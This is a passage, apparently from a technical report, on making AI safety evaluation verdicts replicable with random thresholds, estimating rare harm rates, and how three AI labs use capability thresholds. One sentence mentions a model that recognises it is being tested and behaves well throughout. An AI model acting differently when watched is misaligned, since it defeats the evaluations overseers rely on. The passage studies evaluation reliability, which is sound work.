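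The developer can build one large pool of test items and split it at random between the teams. With 148,000 prompts per run, two teams need a pool of 296,000. Neither half is harder than the other except by chance, and the typical gap between them is the same as between two independent samples with the same variance, so the flip chance of 1.13σ/w still applies. A random split also spreads topics evenly, so neither team gets many more copyright requests than the other. But if the pool is unrepresentative, both teams will reach the same misleading verdict.

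When a grader has to change, the developer can run the old and new graders on the same stored responses and measure the shift. If the graders disagree on a share c of m responses, about equally in both directions, the standard error of the estimated shift is approximately √(c/m). If c is 1%, reducing the standard error to 0.05 points takes 40,000 responses. The developer can then correct the new rate for the shift, and the remaining error would by itself flip about 4% of verdicts. With the 512 answers in *FAER*, the 95% confidence interval for the shift ran from 6.0 to 10.9 points, nearly five times as wide as the refusal test's threshold range.

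Far fewer common items are enough to detect a large shift. Sunkavalli found that rescoring the same 20 essays with both versions would usually reveal four of the five changes, while the smallest change needed about 100. On average, a correction based on 100 essays also removed the 133-point drop in the average score almost exactly, though any one correction was typically off by 6.6 points on the 1,000-point scale.

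But correcting a grader's average score doesn't necessarily correct its pass rate. With a pass mark of 600, one severe grader wrongly failed 56% of all essays and wrongly passed 1%, judged by the human scores, so its pass rate was 55 points too low. After Sunkavalli corrected the grader's average score, it wrongly failed 10% and wrongly passed 16%, so its pass rate was 6 points too high. A developer should therefore calibrate the rate that the gate compares with r, using responses from the model being tested, since a grader's errors vary from model to model.

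All of this requires the developer to keep every response from the first run. If the old grader is no longer available, the second team can regrade those stored responses with its own grader. This may change the first verdict, but both runs then have the same true rate, so the original flip chance applies again.

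## Tests for rare, catastrophic harm

A model with a true rate of 3% gives the grader plenty of bad responses to count. The most serious harms may be so rare that a whole test produces none, and a natural gate for them passes a model only if no response is harmful. Suppose such a gate uses 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests. It passes a model with probability (1 − p)⁵²⁰:

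| True rate | Chance that the gate passes the model | Chance that two runs disagree | Likelihood ratio of a clean result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 1% | 0.07 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59% | 48% | 0.77 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95% | 10% | 0.97 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 1% | 0.997 |

The gate is equally stable when the harm occurs at a rate of 1 in 100 and 1 in 100,000, because it almost always detects the harm at the first rate and almost always misses it at the second. The flip rate alone can't distinguish these cases, and it would be zero for a gate that passed every model without testing it.

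### What a clean result can show

The last column of the table measures how informative a clean result is. It uses the ratio from *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), which is the chance of a clean result from a model with an elevated harm rate divided by the chance of one from a model with an acceptable rate. In the table, the acceptable rate is half the rate in the first column. A ratio of 1 means the clean result is no evidence either way.

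If the rates are 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, the likelihood ratio is 0.77, so someone who thought both equally likely should now give the higher rate a probability of 44%. With the lower rate still half the higher, that probability would be almost exactly 50% if the higher rate were 1 in 100,000 and 7% if it were 1 in 100.

Kaur uses the term "evidential ceiling" for the largest factor by which one result can shift the odds within a fixed testing budget. Rescoring the same responses can't raise this ceiling. Using a random threshold is a form of rescoring, so it can make two teams agree more often, but it doesn't give them any more information about the model.

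A clean result needs about 1.39/p prompts to halve the odds of the higher rate. That is 1,386 prompts when p is 1 in 1,000 and about 139,000 when p is 1 in 100,000. Kaur treats 100,000 prompts as the largest feasible benchmark. With that many, a clean result can't halve the odds if the harm rate is below about 0.0014%, or 1 in 72,000. Halving the odds is also a weak standard. With 100,000 prompts, a clean result can cut them to a hundredth only if the harm rate is above about 1 in 11,000.

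The limit of 100,000 prompts is an assumption about budgets, and a developer could exceed it. But using ten times as many prompts lowers the lowest rate that a benchmark can certify by only a factor of ten.

A larger test can also make the verdict less stable, because it has a real chance of finding the harm. With 100,000 prompts, the zero-failure gate passes a model that fails on 1 in 100,000 prompts only 37% of the time, and two runs disagree 47% of the time, compared with 1% for the smaller test.

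### Prompts that are not independent

Kaur's limits assume approximately independent trials, but benchmarks often contain many variants of one template. Suppose the 520 prompts come in 52 families of ten, and outcomes within a family have a correlation of 0.1. Under the beta-binomial model that Kaur recommends for such data, the gate passes a model with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 about 70% of the time instead of 59%. Two runs with new families each time then disagree 42% of the time instead of 48%, so the similarity between prompts makes the gate slightly more stable but less informative.

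A model that recognises a test and behaves well throughout breaks the assumption more severely. Its responses then all follow from a single decision to behave well, so extra prompts add little evidence, even if the model passes reliably.

### A random threshold between 0.05% and 0.1%

Suppose a developer wants a model to pass at a harm rate of 0.05% or less and fail at 0.1% or more. Current models can have rates between these two. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) notes that OpenAI reported a violation rate of 0.0559% for GPT-5.2 Thinking on internal safety benchmarks.

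The middle half of the band runs from 0.0625% to 0.0875%, so w is 0.025 percentage points. With 520 prompts, drawing r from this range has no effect, because a single harmful response gives a measured rate of 0.19%, which is above every possible r. The rule is therefore the same as the zero-failure gate.

For a model at 0.075%, the formula from the refusal test gives the number of prompts for a 10% flip chance:

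n ≈ 4 × 0.00075 × 0.99925 / (π × 0.1² × 0.00025²) ≈ 1.53 million.

A 5% flip chance takes about 6.1 million.

The cost keeps rising as the harm gets rarer. If p0 is always half of q0, the band is q0/2 wide, and the coin-problem bound of q0/((q0 − p0)²ρ²) becomes 4/(q0ρ²). Making the harm ten times rarer therefore takes ten times as many prompts:

| Must pass at or below | Must fail at or above | Prompts for 99% accuracy, fixed threshold | Prompts for a 10% flip chance, random threshold |
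|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4% | 2,000 | 37,000 |
| 0.05% | 0.1% | 87,000 | 1.5 million |
| 0.005% | 0.01% | 870,000 | 15 million |
| 0.0005% | 0.001% | 8.7 million | 150 million |

The number of harmful responses needed stays roughly constant across these bands. For a model in the middle of any band, a 10% flip chance requires about 1,150 harmful responses. If the model responds harmfully at rate p, finding that many takes about 1,150/p prompts. Early stopping lowers the average number of prompts, but that average still grows as 1/q0.

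Widening the band can reduce the number of prompts needed only so far, because p0 can't go below zero. If the developer set p0 at zero and kept q0 at 0.1%, testing a model at 0.05% would take about 255,000 prompts. The band is then as wide as q0, so the number of prompts needed still grows as 1/q0.

### Making the harm easier to find

A test can use importance sampling, which looks for harm where it is more common and then corrects the estimate to account for this. If the test makes a certain harmful response 100 times as likely as normal, that response counts as one hundredth of a failure. The weighted average is an unbiased estimate of the original rate, so two teams can compare their estimates against the same r. If the estimates are close to normally distributed, the flip chance is still about 1.13σ/w, where σ is now the standard error of the weighted estimate.

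Kim and colleagues measured rare failures on arithmetic problems made from templates. The failures clustered on a few inputs. In one template about juggling balls, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures involved the fraction 2/7. An algorithm learned which inputs were prone to failure and sampled them more often. It typically measured failure rates between 0.01% and 0.1% with a standard error of around 1% of the rate.

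That is precise enough for the gate. At a failure rate of 0.075%, a 10% flip chance requires a standard error of about 3% of the rate, and a standard error of 1% would reduce the flip chance to about 3%. The best case needed 156 times fewer runs than ordinary sampling, but the next largest saving was about 17-fold. A 16-fold saving would cut 1.5 million prompts to about 95,000. It is not known whether harmful responses cluster as neatly as these arithmetic errors. A "failure" here also meant a wrong majority vote among several answers, which filters out the random errors that are hardest to target.

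Harmful responses can also be rare because a model seldom gives them to any particular request. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 harmful requests to Llama 3.1 8B. When the model always chose its most likely next word, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. When they randomly sampled 10,000 answers to each request, at least one was harmful for 74% of the requests.

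Angell and colleagues estimated such probabilities by altering the model's internal activations to make harmful answers more likely, then reweighting the results. Their method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling, and could estimate probabilities near 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. It requires access to the model's weights, which an outside auditor may not have.

Each estimate applies to one exact wording of a request. In one case, a harmless-looking paraphrase raised Llama's probability of a harmful answer from about 1 in 7 million to 1 in 700. A pass/fail test of the average rate over many requests therefore needs a large sample of requests as well as a good estimate for each, just as an agent test needs many tasks as well as reruns.

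At still lower rates, an unbiased estimate may be too noisy to use. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) periodically copied the partly written responses that looked most likely to become toxic and dropped some of the others, adjusting the weights to match. For an event with a probability of 0.00124%, one of the best versions of this method estimated 0.00129% on average, but the standard deviation between runs was 0.002%. That version was about twice as efficient as ordinary sampling. A gate with a proportional band around that rate would still need roughly 43 million samples to bring the chance of a flip down to 10%.

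In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) estimated probabilities as low as 1 in a billion by training a copy of the model to produce the event. For their most easily checked events, those rarer than 1 in 10 million, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling. But with 128 samples per estimate on the small model GPT-2, 95% of estimates were off by a factor of about 16 or less. That is precise enough to tell a one-in-a-million risk from a one-in-a-billion risk, but a band whose ends differ by a factor of two needs far more precision.

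Some methods need only a model's ordinary responses. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimated how often GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 produce extremely long answers, using as few as 200 evaluations. They split the rare event into stages and multiplied the probabilities of moving from each stage to the next. A program assembles the prompts from random numbers. Two teams could reproduce this source of prompts exactly, which suits a random threshold, but Eshra and colleagues warn that the rates for these prompts do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in deployment.

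### Forecasting the rate after release

OpenAI has tested a more realistic source of prompts, de-identified ChatGPT conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) had an unreleased model write the next response in these conversations. Their predicted misbehaviour rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates after release. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was 21-fold, for using the browser as a calculator while appearing to search the web.

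A gate could compare the simulated rate with r, and two teams that drew conversations from the same pool would agree as often as the formula predicts. But they would also share any error in the simulation. Williams and colleagues traced most of the largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments.

Tests based on real conversations can also miss rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations and correcting the estimate for the oversampling, which is importance sampling again.

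Another option is to extrapolate from a smaller test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated each request's probability of producing a harmful answer, fitted a line to the ten highest values on a transformed scale, and extended it to forecast the risk from many more requests. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk.

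Such a forecast is a number, so a developer could compare it with a random threshold. But the forecast depends on which requests are sampled. If the errors were normal on a logarithmic scale and independent between teams, limiting the chance of a flip to 10% would require a threshold range spanning more than seven powers of ten. Errors common to both teams would narrow that range, but probably not to anywhere close to a factor of two. Such forecasts are better suited to deciding which risks need closer measurement.

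### Red teaming and evidence without a harm rate

In red teaming, people or programs search for prompts that make a model fail. Kaur gives an illustrative campaign that succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If the campaign fails, the likelihood ratio is 0.1/0.9, or 0.11, which is as much evidence that the model is acceptable as about 4,400 clean benchmark prompts at a harm rate of 1 in 1,000. If the campaign instead succeeded against 85% of acceptable models, its failure would provide much less evidence. Developers therefore need to try the same procedure on both acceptable models and models known to be unsafe. Kaur finds that they almost never report even the results for unsafe models.

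A campaign counts as one trial, however many prompts it contains, because each prompt depends on the responses to earlier ones. With Kaur's figures, two single-campaign verdicts on the same model would disagree 18% of the time. Testers could instead run many campaigns and compare the share that succeed with a random threshold, r. If r were drawn from between 30% and 70%, and half of all campaigns could break the model, the test would need about 200 independent campaigns to reduce the chance of a flip to 10%. Automated attackers might make that many campaigns feasible.

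The verdict would reflect how easily a determined attacker can break the model, not how often ordinary users will encounter the harm. Jones and colleagues add that testers who search for failures can find some that are too rare to matter in practice and miss others by looking in the wrong place.

Kaur recommends relying on other evidence for harms below the rate that any feasible benchmark can certify. A study of how much a model helps people with a dangerous task produces a difference between two groups, with a standard error, so a random threshold could apply to it. Research into a model's internal workings and structured expert judgement may be more informative about a very rare harm than millions of clean responses, but they often produce no rate. A shared threshold can't stop two groups of experts from reaching opposite conclusions if neither has a number to compare with the threshold.

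## A safety framework with twenty tests at once

Expert panels and other evidence without a rate are hard to stabilise, but tests that produce rates also become much harder to stabilise when a developer runs many of them. Suppose a developer's safety framework, its rules for linking test results to decisions, contains twenty refusal tests, each for a different kind of harm. Every test has the ambiguous band from 2% to 4% and a random threshold between 2.5% and 3.5%. The model's true rate is 3% on every test.

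With 148,000 prompts per test, each verdict has a 5% chance of flipping on a rerun. If the developer draws the twenty thresholds separately and uses different prompts for each test, the chance that two teams running the whole framework disagree on at least one verdict is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

### The cost of handling each test separately

The chance that any verdict flips is at most the sum of the individual flip chances. To hold the total at 5%, the developer can therefore allow each of the twenty tests a 0.25% chance, a twentieth of the original. The number of prompts grows with the inverse square of the flip chance, so each test needs 400 times as many. This raises the number from 148,000 to 59 million per test, and from 3 million to 1.19 billion for the whole framework.

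For N tests, each one gets a flip chance of ρ/N and needs on the order of (N/ρ)² items, so the total number of items grows as N³/ρ². Doubling the number of tests therefore requires eight times as many items.

Theorists call this the N-coin problem: solving the coin problem for N coins at once. A ρ-replicable rule must give the same complete list of answers in both runs with probability at least 1 − ρ. Hopkins and colleagues give the example of an epidemiologist who measures how common N diseases are in one population and wants all the findings to replicate together.

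Using a single random number to place all twenty thresholds at the same point in their bands does not reduce the number of items needed. If the model's true rates were spread out across the bands, almost any draw would put some threshold close to the model's true rate on that test, and the chances of a flip would still add up across the tests. To save items, the threshold for one test has to depend on the results of the others.

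### Cells with less boundary

The reason is easiest to see with two tests. The model's true rates on the two tests can be plotted as a point on a graph, with one test on each axis. Each team's measured rates form a dot near that point. Rounding both rates to random grids lays a randomly placed grid of squares over the graph, and each team reports the square that contains its dot. The teams' reports differ if a grid line runs between their dots, so the greater the total length of the grid lines, the more often the teams disagree.

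The lines of a honeycomb are 7% shorter in total than those of a square grid whose cells have the same area. Each team would find the hexagon that contains its dot and report the verdicts for the hexagon's centre. Some edges of a hexagon are slanted, so how often a model fails one test now depends slightly on its rate in the other.

With N tests, the sheet becomes an N-dimensional space and the lines become walls. Compact cells reduce the wall area much more here than they reduce line length on the sheet. *Optimal tiling of the Euclidean space using symmetric bodies* (2020) compares a cube of volume 1, whose surface is 2N, with the best space-filling bodies, whose surface is only of order √N. A ball, which has the least surface of any shape of the same volume, also has a surface of order √N. In *Asymptotic isoperimetry for parallelohedra*, Novaga and Song (2026) proved that as the number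 of dimensions grows, the surface of the best convex cell that fills space by repeating itself approaches √2 times that of a ball of equal volume.

The number of items per test grows with the square of the wall area. Cubes therefore need on the order of N² items per test and N³ in total, while compact cells need on the order of N per test and N² in total. In *Replicability in Reinforcement Learning*, Karbasi, Yang and colleagues (2023) had found the same difference for programs that learn by trial and error, where separate random choices require N³ samples and coordinated ones require N².

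Hopkins and colleagues showed how to use any such tiling for measurement. Every team applies the same random shift and rotation to its measured point, then finds the cell the point lands in. The rotation matters because the gap between two teams' points combines the errors of all N tests, and a gap pointing straight at a cell wall would cause many flips. After a random rotation, only about 1/√N of the gap's length points towards the wall.

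For twenty tests, the reduction in prompts is smaller than the formulas suggest. In 20 dimensions, a cube of volume 1 has a surface area of 40, and a ball of the same volume has 16.7. Even ball-shaped cells, which can't fill space without gaps, would cut the number of prompts only by a factor of 5.8, from 1.19 billion to about 206 million. The true reduction would be smaller still, because a ball reaches further from its centre than a cube does in the direction of any one test, so the cells would have to shrink to keep the verdicts accurate.

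### Why the tilings are slow to use

A team has to find the cell that contains its measured point. With cubes, it rounds each rate. In many compact tilings, each cell consists of the points closest to one point of a regular lattice, and finding the closest lattice point is computationally hard. For all known tilings whose surface is within a constant factor of the minimum, the time needed to find the cell grows exponentially with N. The best tiling with a fast method, published in 2004, improves on cubes only by slightly less than a factor of log N.

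Exponential time is a problem mainly for large frameworks. If the time for N tests grew as 2ᴺ, twenty tests would take about a million steps, but a hundred would take about 10³⁰. Hopkins and colleagues also show that a very long one-time computation could produce a table that makes every later look-up fast.

They prove that the link with geometry works in both directions. Any replicable method that estimates N rates at once from few samples also produces a tiling with small surface area, and a fast method produces one with fast look-up. A developer who measures every test with a fixed number of items therefore can't avoid the geometric problem with a cleverer statistical method.

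The same link gives a lower bound. Once the random choices are fixed, two runs often disagree about any model within roughly one standard error of a wall. A ρ-replicable rule must keep these strips to a share of about ρ of the whole space, and geometry limits how little wall the cells can have. Hopkins and colleagues conclude that the total number of items must be at least of order

N² / (ρ²(q0 − p0)² log³N).

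The bound applies to rules that fix the number of items for each test in advance, with p0 and q0 between 25% and 75%, ρ below 10% and an error probability below one third. It therefore covers twenty capability tests with bands from 50% to 60%, but not twenty refusal tests with bands from 2% to 4%. The bound is informative only for large N. With twenty tests, log³N is about 27, which more than cancels the extra factor of N.

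### Stopping early instead

A developer can avoid tilings by using early stopping, which makes the average number of items per test grow with 1/ρ instead of 1/ρ². With a flip chance of ρ/N per test, each test needs on the order of N/ρ items on average, and all N tests together need on the order of N²/ρ. Hopkins and colleagues get this result with separately drawn thresholds and no difficult computation.

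Suppose each refusal test in the framework pauses after 37,000 prompts and again each time the total quadruples, up to a maximum of 59 million. The test stops at the first pause if the measured rate is more than 0.3 percentage points from r, and the required distance halves at each later pause. A test with a true rate of 3% then needs about 2.5 million prompts on average, so the twenty tests together need about 50 million instead of 1.19 billion. The chance that any verdict flips stays at about 5%.

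Most real models would probably need fewer prompts, because a test whose true rate is well outside the band stops at the first pause. If only three of the twenty rates were at 3%, the average would be about 8 million.

An unlucky draw can still put several thresholds close to the model's true rates. Hopkins and colleagues therefore limit the total number of prompts, and any tests still running at the limit finish with ordinary, less stable verdicts. With a limit of 200 million prompts, fewer than 1% of runs on the model at 3% would be cut short, and the developer would no longer have to plan for the full 1.19 billion.

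The guarantee holds even if the tests are not independent. A developer could grade one response for several kinds of harm, and any resulting correlation between the verdicts would not raise the total flip chance above the sum of the individual tests' flip chances. The lower bound does not apply to rules that adapt to their results, so nobody knows whether such a rule could do substantially better than N².

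### Letting a few verdicts differ

A developer could also promise only approximate replicability, a weaker guarantee that Hopkins and colleagues define for the N-coin problem. Under this guarantee, a rerun counts as a failure only if the two runs disagree on more than R of the N verdicts. Each test can then have a flip chance of roughly R/N, so with early stopping the tests need about N²/R samples in total. A matching lower bound holds for rules with fixed sample sizes, again up to logarithmic factors and for rates between 25% and 75%.

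The gain is large even without early stopping. The table gives the cost of keeping the chance of a larger disagreement at 5%, if the twenty tests use separate thresholds and separate prompts:

| Verdicts that may differ | Flip chance allowed per test | Prompts for all 20 tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 1.19 billion |
| 1 | 1.8% | 23 million |
| 2 | 4.2% | 4.2 million |
| 3 | 7.1% | 1.5 million |

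Allowing one verdict to differ reduces the amount of testing needed by a factor of about 50, because two flips in the same pair of runs are much rarer than one. This assumes the flips are independent. If several tests grade the same responses, their verdicts can flip together, and the permitted probability of a flip on each test has to be smaller.

A regulator could reasonably accept one disagreement out of twenty if an inspector is rerunning the framework to check that a developer reported honestly. That tolerance is not reasonable if each verdict triggers its own safeguard, because the guarantee doesn't limit which verdict may flip, so it could be the one on help with biological weapons.

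The regulator could instead require more stability from the most serious tests. Suppose two critical tests each have a 1% chance of flipping, and there is a 3% chance that more than one of the other eighteen verdicts differs. The total chance of breaking the promise is still at most 5%, and the framework needs about 37 million prompts.

An inspector who plans to rerun only one test needs even fewer prompts. *Approximate Replicability in Learning* studies a similar guarantee, called pointwise replicability, for programs that label data. The answer for any one fixed input must be stable, but the full set of answers need not be. In the framework, each test then has a 5% chance of flipping, and the total is 3 million prompts. The inspector has to choose the test without looking at the developer's results, since a test whose measured rate was close to r is much more likely to flip. Pointwise replicability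 still requires shared randomness.

Another option is to report only the worst results. Hopkins and colleagues give a method that replicably names at least K of the N coins whose rates are close to the highest, using a total number of flips that grows as N^(4/3)K^(2/3). A developer would learn which harms to work on first, but would not get a verdict on the rest.

### When only the release decision matters

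Many frameworks could use the twenty verdicts only to make one decision, such as releasing the model if it passes every test. If the full list of verdicts is stable, any decision based on it is at least as stable. Hopkins and colleagues prove this even for procedures that use earlier results to choose the next test, so a developer could run an expensive test only after a cheaper one gave a worrying result.

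The decision is often much more stable than the list. Only tests whose true rates lie in or very near the threshold range add any risk of a flip, and one certain failure blocks the release whatever the other results. If all twenty true rates are 3%, each test fails for about half of all thresholds. The model then has about a one in a million chance of passing all twenty, so two teams practically always agree to block it.

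The difficult case is a model that barely passes every test. If its true rates are all 2.55%, it passes each test about 95% of the time and all twenty about 34% of the time. Two teams testing it with 148,000 prompts per test reach opposite release decisions 25% of the time. A developer could easily produce such a model by adjusting it until it just passes. With separate thresholds, guaranteeing a 5% flip chance for every possible model requires most of the prompts that a stable list would.

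Here it helps to draw one random threshold r between 2.5% and 3.5% and use it in every test. The model passes all twenty tests exactly when its highest measured rate is at or below r, so two teams disagree only if r falls between their highest rates. If measurement errors are independent and close to normal, the highest of several measured rates varies no more than the noisiest single rate. The chance of a flip is therefore at most 1.41σ/w, however many tests there are.

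| True rates, with 148,000 prompts per test | Some verdict on the list flips, separate thresholds | Release decision flips, separate thresholds | Release decision flips, one shared r |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at 3%, nineteen at 1% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| All twenty at 3% | 64% | under 0.1% | 2.6% |
| All twenty at 2.55% | 58% | 25% | 2.4% |

For rates around 3%, about 233,000 prompts per test are enough to guarantee a flip chance of 5% or less. The framework's twenty tests therefore need 4.7 million prompts in total, compared with 1.19 billion for a stable list. The rule follows the canonical form of Aamand and colleagues and uses the highest measured rate as its score. If the bands differ between tests, the developer can express each rate as a fraction of the way across its own band. If the framework tolerates two failures, the score is the third-highest rate instead.

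This stabilises the decision, but two teams that both block a model may still disagree about which tests it failed.

### Rerunning the whole evaluation

Some evaluations combine their evidence without producing a single score. A developer can still treat the whole evaluation as one pass/fail test, rerun it many times, and compare the fraction of runs that pass with a random threshold.

An evaluation that is right only two times in three needs about 1,150 runs for a 5% flip chance, but a more accurate one needs far fewer. Suppose each run gives each of the twenty tests 2,000 prompts and a fixed threshold of 3%. A run then passes a model with every rate at 2% about 98% of the time, and a model with at least one rate at 4% at most about 1% of the time. The random threshold for the share of runs that pass can therefore lie anywhere between 5% and 95%, and about 157 runs are enough. At 40,000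 prompts per run, this takes 6.3 million prompts, only about a third more than the method based on the highest rate.

For other questions, treating the whole test as a coin can require many more samples than a method designed for the question. One example is testing whether two data sources have the same distribution over a large number of categories. Treating that test as a coin makes the leading term in the sample size grow as 1/ρ², and Aamand and colleagues reduced this to 1/ρ^(2/3). At a ρ of 5%, those factors are 400 and about 7.

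The method also assumes that every run is independent. An evaluation that ends in a vote by an expert panel would need a new panel for each run. Even if a single panel were as accurate as the run of twenty tests, the developer would have to convene about 157 panels.

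## How Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI use thresholds

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each publish a list of capability levels that call for stronger safeguards. People decide whether a model has reached a level, never from a test score alone but from scores together with expert opinion and other evidence. The framework of twenty tests, by contrast, reduced every risk to a measured rate.

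A random threshold can be applied only to a number. The developer also has to agree in advance which values must pass and which must fail, and a second team has to be able to draw a fresh sample from the same source. Some parts of the three companies' processes, mostly the early ones, could meet these conditions.

| Company | Numbers set in advance | What a result near the line triggers | Who decides |
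|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | For AI research only: double the earlier rate of progress | Safeguards as a precaution | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Google DeepMind | Alert thresholds, which may rest on scores or on expert assessment | A closer assessment and a response plan | Google, with outside experts as needed |
| OpenAI | "Indicative thresholds" for automated tests | Review by an advisory group, which may ask for more evidence | OpenAI's leadership, on the group's advice |

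### Anthropic's thresholds

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes most of its thresholds in words. For example, a model crosses one threshold if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. Instead, its experts write a risk report, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, make the final decision.

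Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research does include a number. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic also considers the threshold met if it observes or expects AI progress at double the earlier rate, plausibly because of automation. At that rate, one year brings two years of ordinary progress, so if an ordinary year multiplies the effective scale of AI systems by 9, the faster year multiplies it by 81.

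Informed people have disagreed about whether Anthropic has reached this threshold. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, agreed with Anthropic in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. In November Anthropic determined that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that a document dated one day earlier stated that Anthropic's newest model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Both statements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other concerns the company's overall rate of progress.

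A random threshold would do little to resolve such disagreements. AI progress happens only once, so two assessors can't draw independent samples of it. They differ mainly because they use different methods. Suppose one estimates that progress is 1.6 times as fast as before and the other 1.9 times. If r were drawn between 1.5 and 2, it would fall between their estimates 60% of the time, and they would disagree about whether Anthropic had reached the threshold. With a threshold fixed at 2, they would agree that it had not.

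The verdict also affects Anthropic's decisions less directly than it once did. Under the first version of the policy, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The current policy separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it can't commit to following unilaterally.

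### The zone of ambiguity is not an ambiguous band

When Anthropic (2026) rewrote the policy in February 2026, it admitted that preset capability levels had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Some models had clearly come close to a threshold, but the company could not tell whether they had passed it, so it applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution.

Anthropic gives biology as an example of this "zone of ambiguity". Its models pass most of the biology tests that it can run quickly and easily, so those tests no longer support a strong argument that the risk is low. Passing them does not show that the risk is high either, because making a weapon takes more than answering test questions.

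In Anthropic's zone of ambiguity, nobody knows which score corresponds to a dangerous ability. This differs from the ambiguous band of a replicable gate, where the developer has already decided which rates are acceptable. If a model scores 95% on an easy biology test in every run, it gets the same verdict every time, with or without a random threshold, but the company still does not know how dangerous the model is.

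A harder test could measure the danger more directly. Anthropic has supported an extensive laboratory trial, but the results remain ambiguous. Suppose a trial compares two groups on a laboratory task, and 20% of people succeed without the model and 40% succeed with it. The developer accepts a difference of 10 points or less, rejects a difference of 30 or more, and draws the random threshold r between 15 and 25 points.

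With 50 people in each group, the standard error of the difference is 8.9 points, and two such trials give opposite verdicts 47% of the time. Reducing that to 10% would take about 5,100 people in each group. Anthropic reports that more powerful models are available by the time these studies finish, so a second trial's verdict would apply to an outdated model.

### Google DeepMind's alert thresholds

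Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm if Google added no safeguards. Google also sets an alert threshold for each level, to warn that a model may reach that level before the next full assessment. The alert may depend on test results, expert assessments or other information, so the threshold is a numerical cutoff only if Google bases it on a score.

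When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google assesses how close it is to the critical level and prepares a response plan. Most plans focus on safeguards. But if Google judges that the risk is acceptable and the model is far from the critical level, the plan may include moving the alert threshold. Google acknowledges that its assessments will often involve some subjective analysis.

If an alert depended on a score, a random threshold could make the alert more stable, but only if Google kept the same threshold r for every rerun on that model. Suppose r is 48% and the first team measures 51%, which triggers an alert. Google investigates, finds no serious risk and raises the threshold to 58%. A second team that also measures 51% will report no alert under the new threshold. Google could avoid this by applying the new threshold only to later models.

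### OpenAI's indicative thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels for each kind of risk. A model at the High level could significantly increase the risk of severe harm through existing routes, and OpenAI requires safeguards before releasing it. A model at the Critical level could open an unprecedented route to severe harm, and OpenAI requires safeguards even during its development. OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that this framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

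OpenAI starts with automated tests, for which it sets "indicative thresholds" in advance. These are scores that suggest a model may have reached a given capability level. This method is the closest of the three companies' to the gates in the earlier examples, but an internal Safety Advisory Group then weighs the scores with all the other evidence. The group can conclude that the model has or has not reached the capability level, or ask for a "deep dive", such as expert red teaming or a laboratory study.

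A shared random threshold could replace an indicative threshold. Two teams with enough test items would then usually agree on whether a model's scores warrant a closer look, though two advisory groups could still reach different conclusions from the same scores.

A final decision may depend little on a numerical threshold, as OpenAI's handling of its model Astra shows. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, announced that the company could not rule out, based on test results and expert assessments, that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. By 1 September, according to *Path to Astra* (2026), the company had concluded from further evidence that Astra did meet the Critical level.

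This was not a flip, because OpenAI had gathered new kinds of evidence instead of repeating a test. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, so no value of r could have changed a verdict based on that score. Because Astra might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built another test from 20 more recent flaws. With only 20 tasks, a success rate of 50% has a standard error of 11 points, which is far too large for a stable verdict near a threshold. Experts also had Astra attack a well-protected browser and operating system, where it found unknown flaws and combined them into working attacks. This is strong evidence of the ability, but it doesn't provide a success rate to compare with a threshold.

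Since then OpenAI has put more weight on written arguments. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, calls for structured safety documents before any frontier training run with reinforcement learning continues. OpenAI hopes these documents will eventually become "safety cases", comprehensive arguments about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. A random threshold could stabilise a test result cited in such an argument, but not the argument itself.

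A later proposal does include a number that teams could measure repeatedly. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants to use perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests to judge when a model reaches an agreed limit. A team can average perplexity over a lot of text, so sampling noise could be very small. But the proposal doesn't set an exact threshold, and a random threshold has to be drawn from an agreed band around that value.

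### Stronger testing changes the true rate

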